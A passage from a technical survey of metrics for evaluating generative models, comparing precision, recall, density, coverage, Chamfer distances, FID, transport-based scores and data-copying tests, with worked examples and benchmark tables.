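In many dimensions, nearly all pairs of points on the real sphere are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the real balls have roughly that radius. If the generated sphere has radius 0.5, its points are about √1.25 ≈ 1.12 from the real ones, so they lie inside the real balls and precision is 1. If the generated sphere has radius 1.5, the distance is about 1.80 and precision is correctly 0. But the generated balls then have a radius of about 2.12, so they contain the real points and recall is 1.

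The repair combines each score with a second one that fails in the opposite direction:

symmetric precision = min( precision, share of generated samples whose own ball contains a real sample )

symmetric recall = min( recall, coverage )

Symmetric precision requires equal sample sizes. By the reasoning used for coverage, its second part has an expected value of N/(N + M) for a perfect model when k = 1. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real ImageNet photographs in place of model output, comparing 10,000 reference images with 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 others. Symmetric precision was 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, as the formula predicts, even though all the images were real.

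### Probabilistic and topological versions

Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, object to the yes-or-no decision at the edge of a ball, as well as to the influence of outliers. They give every ball the same radius R, which is 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth neighbour. A generated sample y then receives a score that fades with distance:

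score(y) = 1 − Π over real x of ( 1 − max(0, 1 − ‖y − x‖/R) )

Each factor is the estimated probability that y lies outside the support around one real sample. Probabilistic precision is the average score, and probabilistic recall is the same calculation with the real and generated samples swapped. An outlier can enlarge R only through the average used to set it, so a few outliers among thousands of samples have little effect.

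Two other versions appeared in the same year. Precision cover and recall cover, by Cheema and Urner, count a ball as covered only if it contains several samples from the other set. Topological precision and recall, by Kim and colleagues, estimate the supports from smoothed densities and topological criteria. Their proof of consistency assumes that the distributions have no tails, as Sykes and colleagues point out. Their method also had not finished comparing two sets of 1,000 points in two dimensions after more than 30 minutes on a laptop, while precision, recall, density and coverage together took less than 0.1 seconds.

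### Clipped density and coverage

A score of 0.7 would be easier to use if it always meant the same thing. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, wanted a score of 1 − x for a model that replaces a share x of good samples with bad ones. Their clipped density changes density in three ways. It caps every real ball's radius at the median radius, which removes the large balls around outliers. It caps each generated sample's contribution at 1, so that central samples can't make up for bad ones:

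raw clipped density = (1/M) × Σ over generated y of min( (number of capped balls containing y) / k, 1 )

Finally, it divides by the score that the real data obtains against itself and caps the result at 1.

Clipped coverage counts how many generated samples each real ball contains, instead of asking whether there are any:

raw clipped coverage = (1/N) × Σ over real x of min( (number of generated samples in the ball of x) / k, 1 )

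This raw score still doesn't fall linearly as bad samples replace good ones, so Salvy and colleagues compute its expected value for every share x of bad samples and convert each raw score to the matching 1 − x. The ordinary coverage score shows why a correction matters. If a share x of an otherwise perfect model's output is noise, the earlier reasoning gives a coverage of about 1 − 1/(2 − x)^k. With k = 5, this is 0.97 for no noise, 0.87 for 50% noise and 0.67 for 75% noise.

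Whether those high values are a fault depends on what coverage should measure. A model that emits 50% noise and is otherwise perfect still produces everything in the real data, so its type II cost is zero by the support-based definition. Clipped coverage gives it 0.5. In the limit of many samples and small balls, the raw score becomes the average of min(Q/P, 1) over real data, which is Σ min(P, Q). That is recall at an exchange rate of t = 1, where omission and invention look the same. Clipped density stays close to the support-based definition, so the pair can still separate the two costs:

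| | Clipped density | Clipped coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pure omission | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pure invention | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In tests by Salvy and colleagues, only their own two scores behaved as intended throughout. When they removed classes of CIFAR-10 photographs from the "generated" set, symmetric precision and precision cover wrongly fell, although every picture was still real. When they put equal shares of noise images into both sets, the α-precision, probabilistic and topological scores moved away from their maximum. They also traced a density of 2.47 for the generator ResFlow to outliers in the real data.

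The best generators scored only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on faces, but 1.0 on ImageNet. Salvy and colleagues read a score of 0.4 as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones, but this doesn't mean people would reject 60% of the images. The top scores also rose with the size of the training set, so they are hard to compare across datasets.

### Splitting coverage into parts

Ordinary coverage lets one generated sample cover any number of real ones. *CADMA* prevents this by pairing samples. A real sample may pair with a generated one inside its ball, each sample may have only one partner, and an algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. To limit the effect of outliers, no ball may have a radius above the average. With N samples of each kind, the method gives three scores:

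capacity-aware coverage = pairs / N

mode dropping = coverage − capacity-aware coverage

mode collapse = (generated samples inside any real ball − pairs) / N

To see what these measure, suppose each outcome in the running examples is a tight cluster of embeddings, far from the other clusters, and every ball covers its own cluster.

| | Five-outcome example | Pure omission | Pure invention |
|---|---|---|---|
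| Coverage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mode dropping | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mode collapse | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the five-outcome example, the 0.1 is the extra probability the model gives outcome 1, which doesn't affect the support-based scores. Capacity-aware coverage is again Σ min(P, Q), so we need the other rows to tell omission from invention.

The term "mode dropping" can mislead, because *CADMA* defines it as too few generated samples in a region but excludes regions that have none. The mode-dropping score is therefore zero for pure omission, where the model misses half of the data, and 0.5 for pure invention, where it misses nothing.

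*CADMA* compared nine recall measures on artificial and CIFAR-10 data while moving samples from several modes into one or replacing them with outliers. The average error was 0.027 for capacity-aware coverage, 0.035 for clipped coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. But the values counted as correct in these tests fell steadily even while the affected modes still had some samples. They match Σ min(P, Q), which the two best measures estimate, rather than the support-based recall that the older scores are meant to estimate.

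The pairing can also point to individual images. *CADMA* found that StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10 generated too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no old-style aircraft or roosters.

The next table gives the scores for the one-dimensional example, with real samples 0, 1, 2 and 3, generated samples 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 6, and k = 1. The clipped coverage is the raw value because four samples are too few for the correction.

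| Scores | Type I side | Type II side |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Density and coverage | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Symmetric | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probabilistic | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Clipped | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| *CADMA* | – | 0.50 |

Three of the four generated samples are realistic, and they cover about half of the real range. The probabilistic recall is still too high because the outlier is one of only four points, so averaging the radii barely reduces its effect.

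### Sanity checks on the whole family

Each repair came with tests that showed its advantages. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected those tests, added some for tabular data and ran them all on six pairs of scores. Every test compares two simple artificial distributions for which the right behaviour is clear:

- Two Gaussians have different means or different widths, in some cases with an outlier or an extra heavy-tailed variable.
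- The model drops modes, invents them, or covers two modes with a single wide one.
- The two distributions lie on separate surfaces, such as nested spheres, or a ball inside a ring.
- Two cubes overlap by 20% of their volume, and the sample sizes vary.
- The distributions differ in only one of many dimensions, or one is a rounded copy of the other.

A program checked 14 criteria for whether each score behaved correctly, such as falling when the distributions move apart. Another 13 asked whether it came within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Counting the passes in their results gives this table:

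| Scores | Behaviour, type I side (of 14) | Behaviour, type II side (of 14) | Values, type I side (of 13) | Values, type II side (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Density and coverage | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Symmetric | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Probabilistic | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

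A single outlier made precision, recall and symmetric precision fail. On the nested spheres, only the two symmetric scores and α-precision behaved correctly. Density reached about 200 in some high-dimensional tests. With 1,000 real samples and k = 5, that is the highest possible value, and it means that every generated sample was inside the ball around every real sample. For type II errors, all six scores failed when the model covered two modes with a single wide mode.

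Räisä and colleagues conclude that all of these scores are flawed and that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They anticipate the objection that the artificial data is unrealistic and reply that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones.

The reply is more convincing for some tests than for others. In 64 dimensions, two unit cubes that share 20% of their volume overlap along 97.5% of each side. Shifting one cube onto the other moves each point by about 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart, so any score based on distances between samples will probably miss the shift. Similarly, in the test where only one dimension differs, the two means are 6 apart, which adds 36 to a squared distance that is already about 2,000 when there are 1,000 other dimensions. This failure may matter more in practice, because a small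 flaw in one part of an image could be missed in the same way.

Some tests also depend on a disputed definition. If a model is much wider than the real data, it covers everything but rarely produces anything typical. Räisä and colleagues accepted either a high or a low diversity score in this case, provided that the measure was consistent. They were stricter when the model shrank nine of ten modes together. Recall failed that test because it hardly changed until the modes were almost gone, although a score that measures only the support should stay constant until then.

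### Pentagons, damaged images and the choice of k

Vashist and colleagues argue that the balls themselves are the problem, and they propose using average distances instead. In their simplest example, the real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon in a plane. The generated set is the five corners of a slightly larger, rotated pentagon, plus the point at the centre. The sets share no points, but with k = 1 the precision, recall, coverage and both symmetric scores are all 1. Density is 2.5, because the centre lies in all five real balls and each outer corner lies in two. The two sets also have the same mean and covariance, so a Fréchet distance like FID is zero.

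The example depends on having very few points. If we drew hundreds of samples from the two sets of points, each point would have exact duplicates, so every ball would have radius zero, and precision and recall would both be 0.

In a second experiment, Vashist and colleagues passed 5,000 photographs through Stable Diffusion's encoder, added noise, and decoded the results, which visibly damaged the images. They compared the damaged images with the originals using DINOv2 embeddings and k = 3. From the lowest noise level to the highest, precision and recall stayed at 1.00, density fell from 1.21 to 1.18, and coverage fell from 1.00 to 0.99.

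This shows that a damaged image can stay within a ball, but the design makes that unusually easy. Each damaged image's original is in the reference set, so the image falls within a ball if it is closer to its original than the third most similar of the 4,999 other photographs is. A generator that doesn't copy its reference data lacks this advantage. Damaging a separate set of photographs would have been a fairer test.

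In the experiment with 10,000 to 50,000 real photographs, recall stayed at about 0.5. Vashist and colleagues count this as a failure because a larger sample leaves fewer gaps. Räisä and colleagues instead require a score to settle once the sample is large enough. Their criterion is better for a measure of the distribution Q, because drawing more samples doesn't change Q.

The choice of k has a much larger effect. Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a single-step generator, against 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the coverage expected of a perfect model, 1 − 1/2^k.

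| k | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Vashist and colleagues scored real photographs in the same way, precision was 0.51 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 3, so the model's precision of 0.52 at k = 1 doesn't mean that 48% of its images are unrealistic. The model did as well as real photographs at both settings, and its coverage matched that of a perfect model throughout. This is more likely because these embeddings miss the model's flaws than because it is extremely good. With DINOv2 embeddings, k = 1 and 100,000 generated images, its precision was only 0.20, while the best model in the same comparison reached 0.35.

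In that comparison, a one-step version of the generator IMM had higher recall than the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 running for 250 steps (0.38 against 0.35), but much worse precision (0.09 against 0.26) and FID (8.11 against 1.92). The outlier effect could explain the high recall, because poor samples that lie far apart have large balls, but Vashist and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### What the scores still detect

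Precision and recall do respond separately when a model loses or gains whole groups of outcomes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with ten well-separated modes in two dimensions, five of which were real. When the model covered fewer than five modes, all of them real, precision was perfect and recall equalled the share of real modes covered. When it covered all five and added others, recall was perfect and precision equalled the share of its modes that were real. They also removed a StyleGAN layer that its designers had added to increase variety, which shifted the balance from recall to precision, as expected.

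Vashist and colleagues obtained a similar result with real images. They compared 10,000 photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 50,000 from fewer classes, using k = 3.

| Classes in the "generated" set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| 500 | 0.754 | 0.558 |
| 250 | 0.748 | 0.454 |
| 100 | 0.752 | 0.362 |

Precision hardly changed as classes were removed, because every image was real, but recall fell at each step. The size of that drop is less reliable than its direction, since recall with a tenth of the classes was still about half its value for the full set.

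Recall is much weaker at detecting uneven proportions. When 100 of the 1,000 classes made up 90% of the images instead of 10%, recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that recall "only measures the extent" of a distribution.

Coverage can also reveal a loss of variety that likelihood misses. Naeem and colleagues restricted the random inputs of a small digit generator, which reduced its variety. Its average negative log-likelihood improved slightly, from 41.4 to 40.2, and density stayed at about 0.21, but coverage fell from 0.41 to 0.29.

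Räisä and colleagues recommend ordinary precision and the two probabilistic scores for detecting lost or invented modes. Where outliers matter, they advise against ordinary precision, ordinary recall and symmetric precision. They don't claim that a score must pass every test to be useful.

This evidence all comes from comparisons where only the model changes. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference data, encoder, number of neighbours (k) and sample sizes. The encoder alone can change a score tenfold. For one generator of handwritten digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 with a trained VGG network and 0.491 with a smaller, untrained version of it. A precision of 0.78 is much easier to interpret next to the score of a second set of real data, measured in the same way, because that is the score a perfect model would reach.

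Exact duplicates can ruin a comparison too. Vashist and colleagues built a set of 50,000 real photographs from five copies each of 10,000 images. At k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of every image were copies of it, so all the balls had radius zero. Recall was exactly 0, compared with 0.71 for a set without copies.

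## Measures based on distance and transport

With nearest-neighbour balls, an image at the centre of a ball and one near its edge count as equally realistic, but one just past the edge counts as unrealistic. Some evaluators therefore measure how far each sample is from the other set instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

### Chamfer distances

Vashist and colleagues propose two average distances between embeddings, one for each cost:

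Chamfer-Fidelity = average over generated y of the distance from y to the nearest real x

Chamfer-Coverage = average over real x of the distance from x to the nearest generated y

Lower values are better for both measures, despite their names. A more general version averages the distances to the K nearest samples instead of using only the closest. The name comes from computer vision, where researchers add the two averages to compare three-dimensional shapes. Keeping the averages separate makes it possible to distinguish the two costs.

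In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the real samples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model produces 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and a broken sample at 6. Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.975 with the broken sample and 0.3 without it. Chamfer-Coverage is 0.925 in both cases, whereas the broken sample raised recall from 0.25 to 0.75. But Chamfer-Fidelity is an average, so it is still sensitive to extreme values. If the broken sample were at 60 instead of 6, Chamfer-Fidelity would be about 14.5, almost all of it from that one sample.

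The distances also match the two costs in the five-outcome example if each outcome is a single point and every two points are a distance D apart. Chamfer-Fidelity is then 0.2D and Chamfer-Coverage is 0.3D. For pure omission, they are 0 and 0.5D. In real data, some outcomes resemble each other more than others, so omitting an outcome close to one the model makes adds less to Chamfer-Coverage than omitting one unlike anything it makes.

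For the two pentagons that the ball-based scores failed to distinguish, the distances are about 0.72 and 0.66, which correctly shows that the sets differ. As noise in the damaged photographs increased, Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0, and Chamfer-Coverage rose by almost exactly the same amount, although the damaged set still had a version of every photograph. If all of a model's images move away from the real ones, the distances grow in both directions, so a poor Chamfer-Coverage can reflect poor image quality as well as missing variety.

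### The ImageNet benchmark

Vashist and colleagues used the two distances to compare published ImageNet generators. They took 100,000 images from each model and 100,000 real training images, computed DINOv2 embeddings, scaled each embedding to length 1 and multiplied the distances by 100. The table shows some of the results, where "passes" is the number of times the network runs to make one image.

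| Model | Passes | FID | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| IMM | 8 | 1.69 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1 | 1.48 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Drifting-L | 1 | 1.24 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| Priming-L | 1 | 0.93 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| pMF-H | 1 | 1.97 | 59.9 | 53.8 |
| pMF-H, further trained on FID | 1 | 0.39 | 57.5 | 52.9 |

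StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, have nearly the same FID, but the GAN is much worse on both distances. IMM, iMF, Drifting and Priming all have better FID than DiT-XL/2 but are worse on both distances, though some of the differences are small. For example, Priming-L's coverage distance is only 0.2 higher than DiT-XL/2's, which is more than the variation between repeated runs but much less than the gap of 8.7 between StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2.

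Vashist and colleagues conclude that few-step models still trail multi-step ones. Their results support this for the four models they name, but not for every few-step model. The one-step model pMF-H has a slightly better coverage distance than DiT-XL/2, and its further-trained version is better on both distances. However, pMF-H is a larger network, with 956 million parameters compared with 675 million for DiT-XL/2. Each model ran with its developers' default sampling settings, which can affect both costs.

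Comparing BigGAN with the one-step version of IMM is the most useful way to separate the costs. Their fidelity distances are similar, at 81.8 and 80.5, but IMM's coverage distance is lower, at 60.0 against BigGAN's 70.7. IMM's images do look more varied, yet BigGAN has the better FID, at 6.67 against 8.11.

Each score is an average over images, so an evaluator can find which real photographs have no close match and which generated images are farthest from any real one. For all four models that Vashist and colleagues examined this way, the generated images closest to real ones were clean and well formed, and the farthest were cluttered. The cluttered images may be far away partly because their scenes are unusual, since a realistic picture of a cluttered room can also be far from every other photograph.

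### FID's saturation

FID is no longer a reliable guide to the best ImageNet generators. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's training set and its validation photographs, which are real images held back from training. Many recent generators have reported FIDs of about 1.5 or less, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

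The number of images affects the FID score. Vashist and colleagues sampled real photographs from the training set and computed their FID against the full set. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Differences of a few tenths between models are therefore hard to interpret unless the sample sizes match.

Images can also score better than real ones by matching what FID measures, as Chen's noise images did. Yang and colleagues optimised FID directly while training image generators. This is difficult because estimating the covariance reliably takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand. Their method keeps the embeddings of recent images, computes the Fréchet distance over the whole collection, and updates the network using only the newest ones. A one-step generator trained this way reached an FID of 0.72.

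In the benchmark, further training pMF-H on Inception embeddings also improved both of its Chamfer distances, which use DINOv2, so the training did more than exploit the score. But another model, JiT-H, reached the same FID of 0.39 after similar training and had a worse fidelity distance, 61.7 compared with pMF-H's 57.5. Training with a different choice of embeddings gave both models a slightly worse FID of 0.43 but much better fidelity distances, 52.0 for pMF-H and 52.8 for JiT-H.

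FID can get worse as images improve. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that using more computation for each sample made images visibly sharper but worsened FID on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The paper links this to how widely the reference data is spread, and FID behaves better on concentrated datasets.

As a replacement, Yang and colleagues divide a model's Fréchet distance by that of the validation photographs and average the ratio over six encoders. This restores a meaningful scale, because validation photographs score 1 by construction. The best model in their comparison scored 1.89, so the models haven't caught up with real images. However, the average still combines the type I and type II costs into one number.

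### Splitting a transport distance

FID measures the cost of moving the mass of one Gaussian onto another. Wang and colleagues instead compute a transport cost between two sets of text embeddings and split it into a fidelity part and a diversity part. They represent each dataset as weighted points, which can be cluster centres or individual embeddings.

The method needs three quantities. The nearest-neighbour cost A is the average distance from Q's mass to the nearest point of P, which is Chamfer-Fidelity for weighted points. The transport cost W is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to turn Q into P exactly, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. The scale κ is the average distance between two random draws from P. The scores are then

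fidelity = exp( −A/κ )

diversity = exp( −(W − A)/κ )

fidelity × diversity = exp( −W/κ )

W is never smaller than A, because every plan must move each piece of mass at least as far as the nearest point of P. The difference, W − A, arises because the plan must also give each point of P the right amount of mass. Both scores are therefore at most 1. A fidelity of exp(−1), or about 0.37, means the model's text is as far from its nearest reference text as two random reference texts are from each other. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a rough lower limit for high-fidelity text.

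For example, suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 10, while Q has 0.8 of its mass at 1 and 0.2 at 10. Two draws from P are 10 apart half of the time, so κ = 5. The nearest-neighbour cost is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. To match P exactly, we must move 0.5 of the mass from 1 to 0 and another 0.3 from 1 to 10, so

W = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.2

Fidelity is exp(−0.8/5) ≈ 0.85, diversity is exp(−2.4/5) ≈ 0.62, and their product is exp(−3.2/5) ≈ 0.53. If Q instead had half its mass at each of its two points, both A and W would be 0.5 and diversity would be 1. Chamfer-Coverage is 0.5 for both versions of Q, because it depends on where the model's samples are but not on how many are at each point.

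Vashist and colleagues reject transport distances for evaluation partly because W is symmetric and so can't separate the costs. The split by Wang and colleagues avoids this objection, since A changes when P and Q swap places. For pure omission with the two points a distance D apart, A is zero and W is 0.5D, so the whole cost counts against diversity. For pure invention, both are 0.5D, so the whole cost counts against fidelity. (The final scores are undefined in that case because P has only one point, which makes κ zero.)

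The split separates the two costs less well when a model has both faults. In the five-outcome example with all points D apart, A is 0.2D and W is 0.3D. This leaves only 0.1D for diversity, although the model omits 0.3 of the real data, because the transport plan can send the invented mass to the omitted outcomes at no extra cost. Correcting a type I cost can therefore make the diversity score worse. If the model moved its invented mass to outcome 1, it would still omit the same 0.3 of the data, but its diversity score, with κ = 0.7D, would drop from 0.87 to 0.65.

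### Tests on topics and mathematics problems

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on M2D2, a collection of scientific papers and Wikipedia articles labelled by topic. They made ten groups of ten topics, five groups from each source. For each group, they used half of the text from every topic as the reference and scored ten datasets built from the rest, the first with one topic, the second with two, and so on. Diversity should rise as topics are added, and fidelity should stay about the same.

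Diversity rose in all ten groups, by 0.013 to 0.025 per topic, and every trend was statistically significant. Fidelity had a significant trend in only two groups, and the larger trend was 0.005 per topic.

To check that fidelity could fall, the researchers replaced the topics in a dataset one by one with unrelated ones, such as physics, philosophy and art in place of computer science. Fidelity fell, as it should, for both papers and Wikipedia, but by a little under 0.01 per topic, or only about 0.1 for all ten. In 2024, Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted nearest-neighbour precision and recall to text. Their scores gave similar results to the transport scores on the Wikipedia groups, so these tests don't show that the transport scores work better.

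The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with about 7,400 training examples. GPT-4.1 rewrote a small number of seed problems many times, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The seven datasets were about the same size, but their seeds ranged from 0.1% (about seven) to 10% of the original problems. The reference was a separate synthetic set with one rewrite of every original problem, so that differences in writing style would not affect the comparison. The embeddings had no clear clusters, so Wang and colleagues used them individually and approximated W.

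They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K. Test accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with the diversity score (p < 0.001) and −0.670 with fidelity (p = 0.099). A model trained on the full synthetic reference did better than one trained on the original problems, so synthetic text alone doesn't explain the low accuracy from a few seeds.

The experiment varied only the number of seeds, so any score that rises with the number of seeds would also correlate with accuracy. It shows that the diversity score can rank datasets of this kind correctly, but comparing datasets from different sources would be a harder test. With only seven datasets, a correlation of −0.670 also does not establish whether fidelity is related to accuracy.

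### Scale, sample size and shared mass

A transport score can be compared with κ, but a Chamfer distance has no fixed scale. For two sets of 10,000 real ImageNet photographs, Chamfer-Coverage is 10.5 with Inception embeddings and 31.3 with DINOv2. These values don't indicate poor coverage, because a perfect model would have the same distances.

The ImageNet benchmark has no row for real photographs, but another experiment by Vashist and colleagues gives an approximate one. With DINOv2 embeddings not scaled to length 1, the average distance from a real photograph to the nearest of 50,000 others was 26.8. It would be slightly smaller among 100,000 others. The table compares the 26.8 with benchmark results for the same unscaled embeddings.

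| Images | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | below 26.8 | below 26.8 |
| Best model in the benchmark | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 41.5 | 34.5 |

Even the best model's images are therefore farther, in both directions, from the real photographs than the real photographs are from each other. This conclusion depends on the encoder. With Inception embeddings and 10,000 images, the one-step model iMF-XL/2 had distances of 10.50 and 10.65, almost the same as the 10.59 and 10.57 for real photographs.

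Chamfer-Coverage also depends on the size of the generated set. When that set consisted of real photographs, increasing it from 10,000 to 50,000 images reduced Chamfer-Coverage from 10.57 to 9.56, while Chamfer-Fidelity stayed at 10.6. Vashist and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a developer could improve the score just by generating more images. At this rate, though, halving the distance would take tens of thousands of times as many images.

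The remaining weakness of Chamfer distances is that they barely change when a model distributes its probability mass differently among the regions it covers. Vashist and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of classes in a set of 50,000 real photographs.

| Generated set | FID | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes, equal shares | 0.76 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
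| All classes, but 100 of them make up half | 7.72 | 11.21 | 10.26 |
| All classes, but 100 of them make up 90% | 26.64 | 11.23 | 11.14 |
| Only 500 classes | 7.80 | 11.19 | 11.23 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 11.15 | 12.99 |

Dropping classes worsened coverage and left fidelity almost unchanged, as it should. Filling half the set with a tenth of the classes raised FID about as much as dropping 500 classes did, but Chamfer-Coverage hardly changed. Chamfer-Coverage rose more when those classes filled 90% of the set, because the other 900 classes then had about six images each instead of 50. A large enough sample would cover those 900 classes well again and remove most of the increase. Chamfer-Coverage thus follows the support-based definition of the type II cost, and the transport score is more useful when the proportions also matter.

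### Copying the training data

A model that stored its training images and returned them at random would do well on all of these measures. Its type II cost is enormous by the exact definitions, because it can never produce a new image. But the stored images are a sample of real data, so they appear realistic and varied in any comparison based on samples. If the reference set is the training set, as in the ImageNet benchmark, a copied image can have a distance of zero, which is impossible for a new image.

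Experiments confirm that copying improves the usual scores. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), a paper on medical scans, found that FID improved as duplicates of the training images replaced other images. Copying would also minimise the training loss in *ROMS-IMLE*, which trains a generator by reducing the distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. This loss is Chamfer-Coverage. The paper shows smooth transitions between generated faces as evidence that its model did not simply memorise the data.

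The simplest checks flag generated images that are suspiciously close to one training image. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule would miss a copy of any picture that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest distances would be equal.

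Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use a third set of data, real examples held out from training. They measure the distance from each generated and each held-out example to its nearest training example. If the model matches P, the generated example should have the larger distance in half of the comparisons between a generated and a held-out example. A much lower share suggests copying.

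A model may copy training data in one region and produce poor samples in another, and these effects can cancel out in the total score. Meehan and colleagues (2020) therefore divide the data into regions and test each one. For a small generator of handwritten digits, the standardised score was −8.54 in one region, which indicates copying, and +3.30 in another, which indicates samples too far from the training data. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) found that the effects can also cancel out within a region. Its method checks each training example separately and detected low levels of copying that the 2020 test missed.

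*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) proposes a quality score that penalizes copying. It places a Gaussian around each generated sample and narrows those around samples too close to the training data. The narrow Gaussians give held-out images a low probability, which worsens the score.

However, a model's samples can be close to the training set without being copied from it. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, drew real data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and built a model that sampled from a narrower Gaussian without using any training data. Its samples were near the centre, where real data is densest, so they were close to both training and held-out examples. The 2020 test gave a score of −9.8, which wrongly indicates copying. The same effect can lower Chamfer-Fidelity for a model that produces only typical images.

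Majhi and Bagchi correct this by pooling the training and held-out images and repeatedly shuffling their labels. If the model has not memorised anything, the true labels should give about the same result as the shuffled ones. In the Gaussian example, this test correctly found no evidence of copying (p = 0.91).

They applied several tests to small image generators trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10, counting a generated image as a copy if its pixels were very close to those of a training image. The table gives the results for diffusion models with the same length of training.

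| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying nearly stopped when the training set reached 1,000 images, although training three times longer at that size raised the number of copies to 24. The researchers found no copies with 50,000 images, but they compared the samples with only 2,000 of those images, so they could have missed some. A pixel comparison could also miss copies that a model had mirrored or recoloured.

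The generators included GANs and autoencoders. Four copied heavily, and the other 24 copied almost nothing. All the tests detected the four. Among the other 24, the 2020 test flagged ten, a shuffling test based on how often the nearest real image was a training image flagged seven, and a shuffling test that counted only near-duplicates flagged none. The seven flags were not statistical errors, since an overfitted model does depend on its particular training images, but it would be misleading to report them as copying.

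Larger models copy too. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger memorised pictures. They confirmed copying for 36, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false findings to at most 5%. MemBench consists of images that researchers already suspect a model of memorising, so the result doesn't show how often the model copies in ordinary use.

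## How training and sampling choices trade one cost for the other

Developers can change a model's type I and type II costs by choosing a different training objective, changing how they sample from the trained network, or discarding some of its output. Most of these choices lower one cost and raise the other.

### Temperature and truncation

The simplest sampling control for a language model is the temperature, τ. It changes the probability of each possible next token x to

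Q_τ(x) = Q(x)^(1/τ) / Σ Q(y)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens y. A temperature of 1 leaves Q unchanged. Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal.

Suppose people complete the sentence "My aunt keeps her spare keys in the ..." with "drawer" 45% of the time, "hall" 28%, "garage" 17% and "piano" 10%. The model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12% and 3%, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 100 words that make no sense there.

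| Setting | "piano" | All nonsense words | Recall at t = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.82 |
| τ = 1 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.96 |
| τ = 1.2 | 0.038 | 0.223 | 0.98 |
| τ = 2 | 0.035 | 0.647 | 0.71 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.96 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

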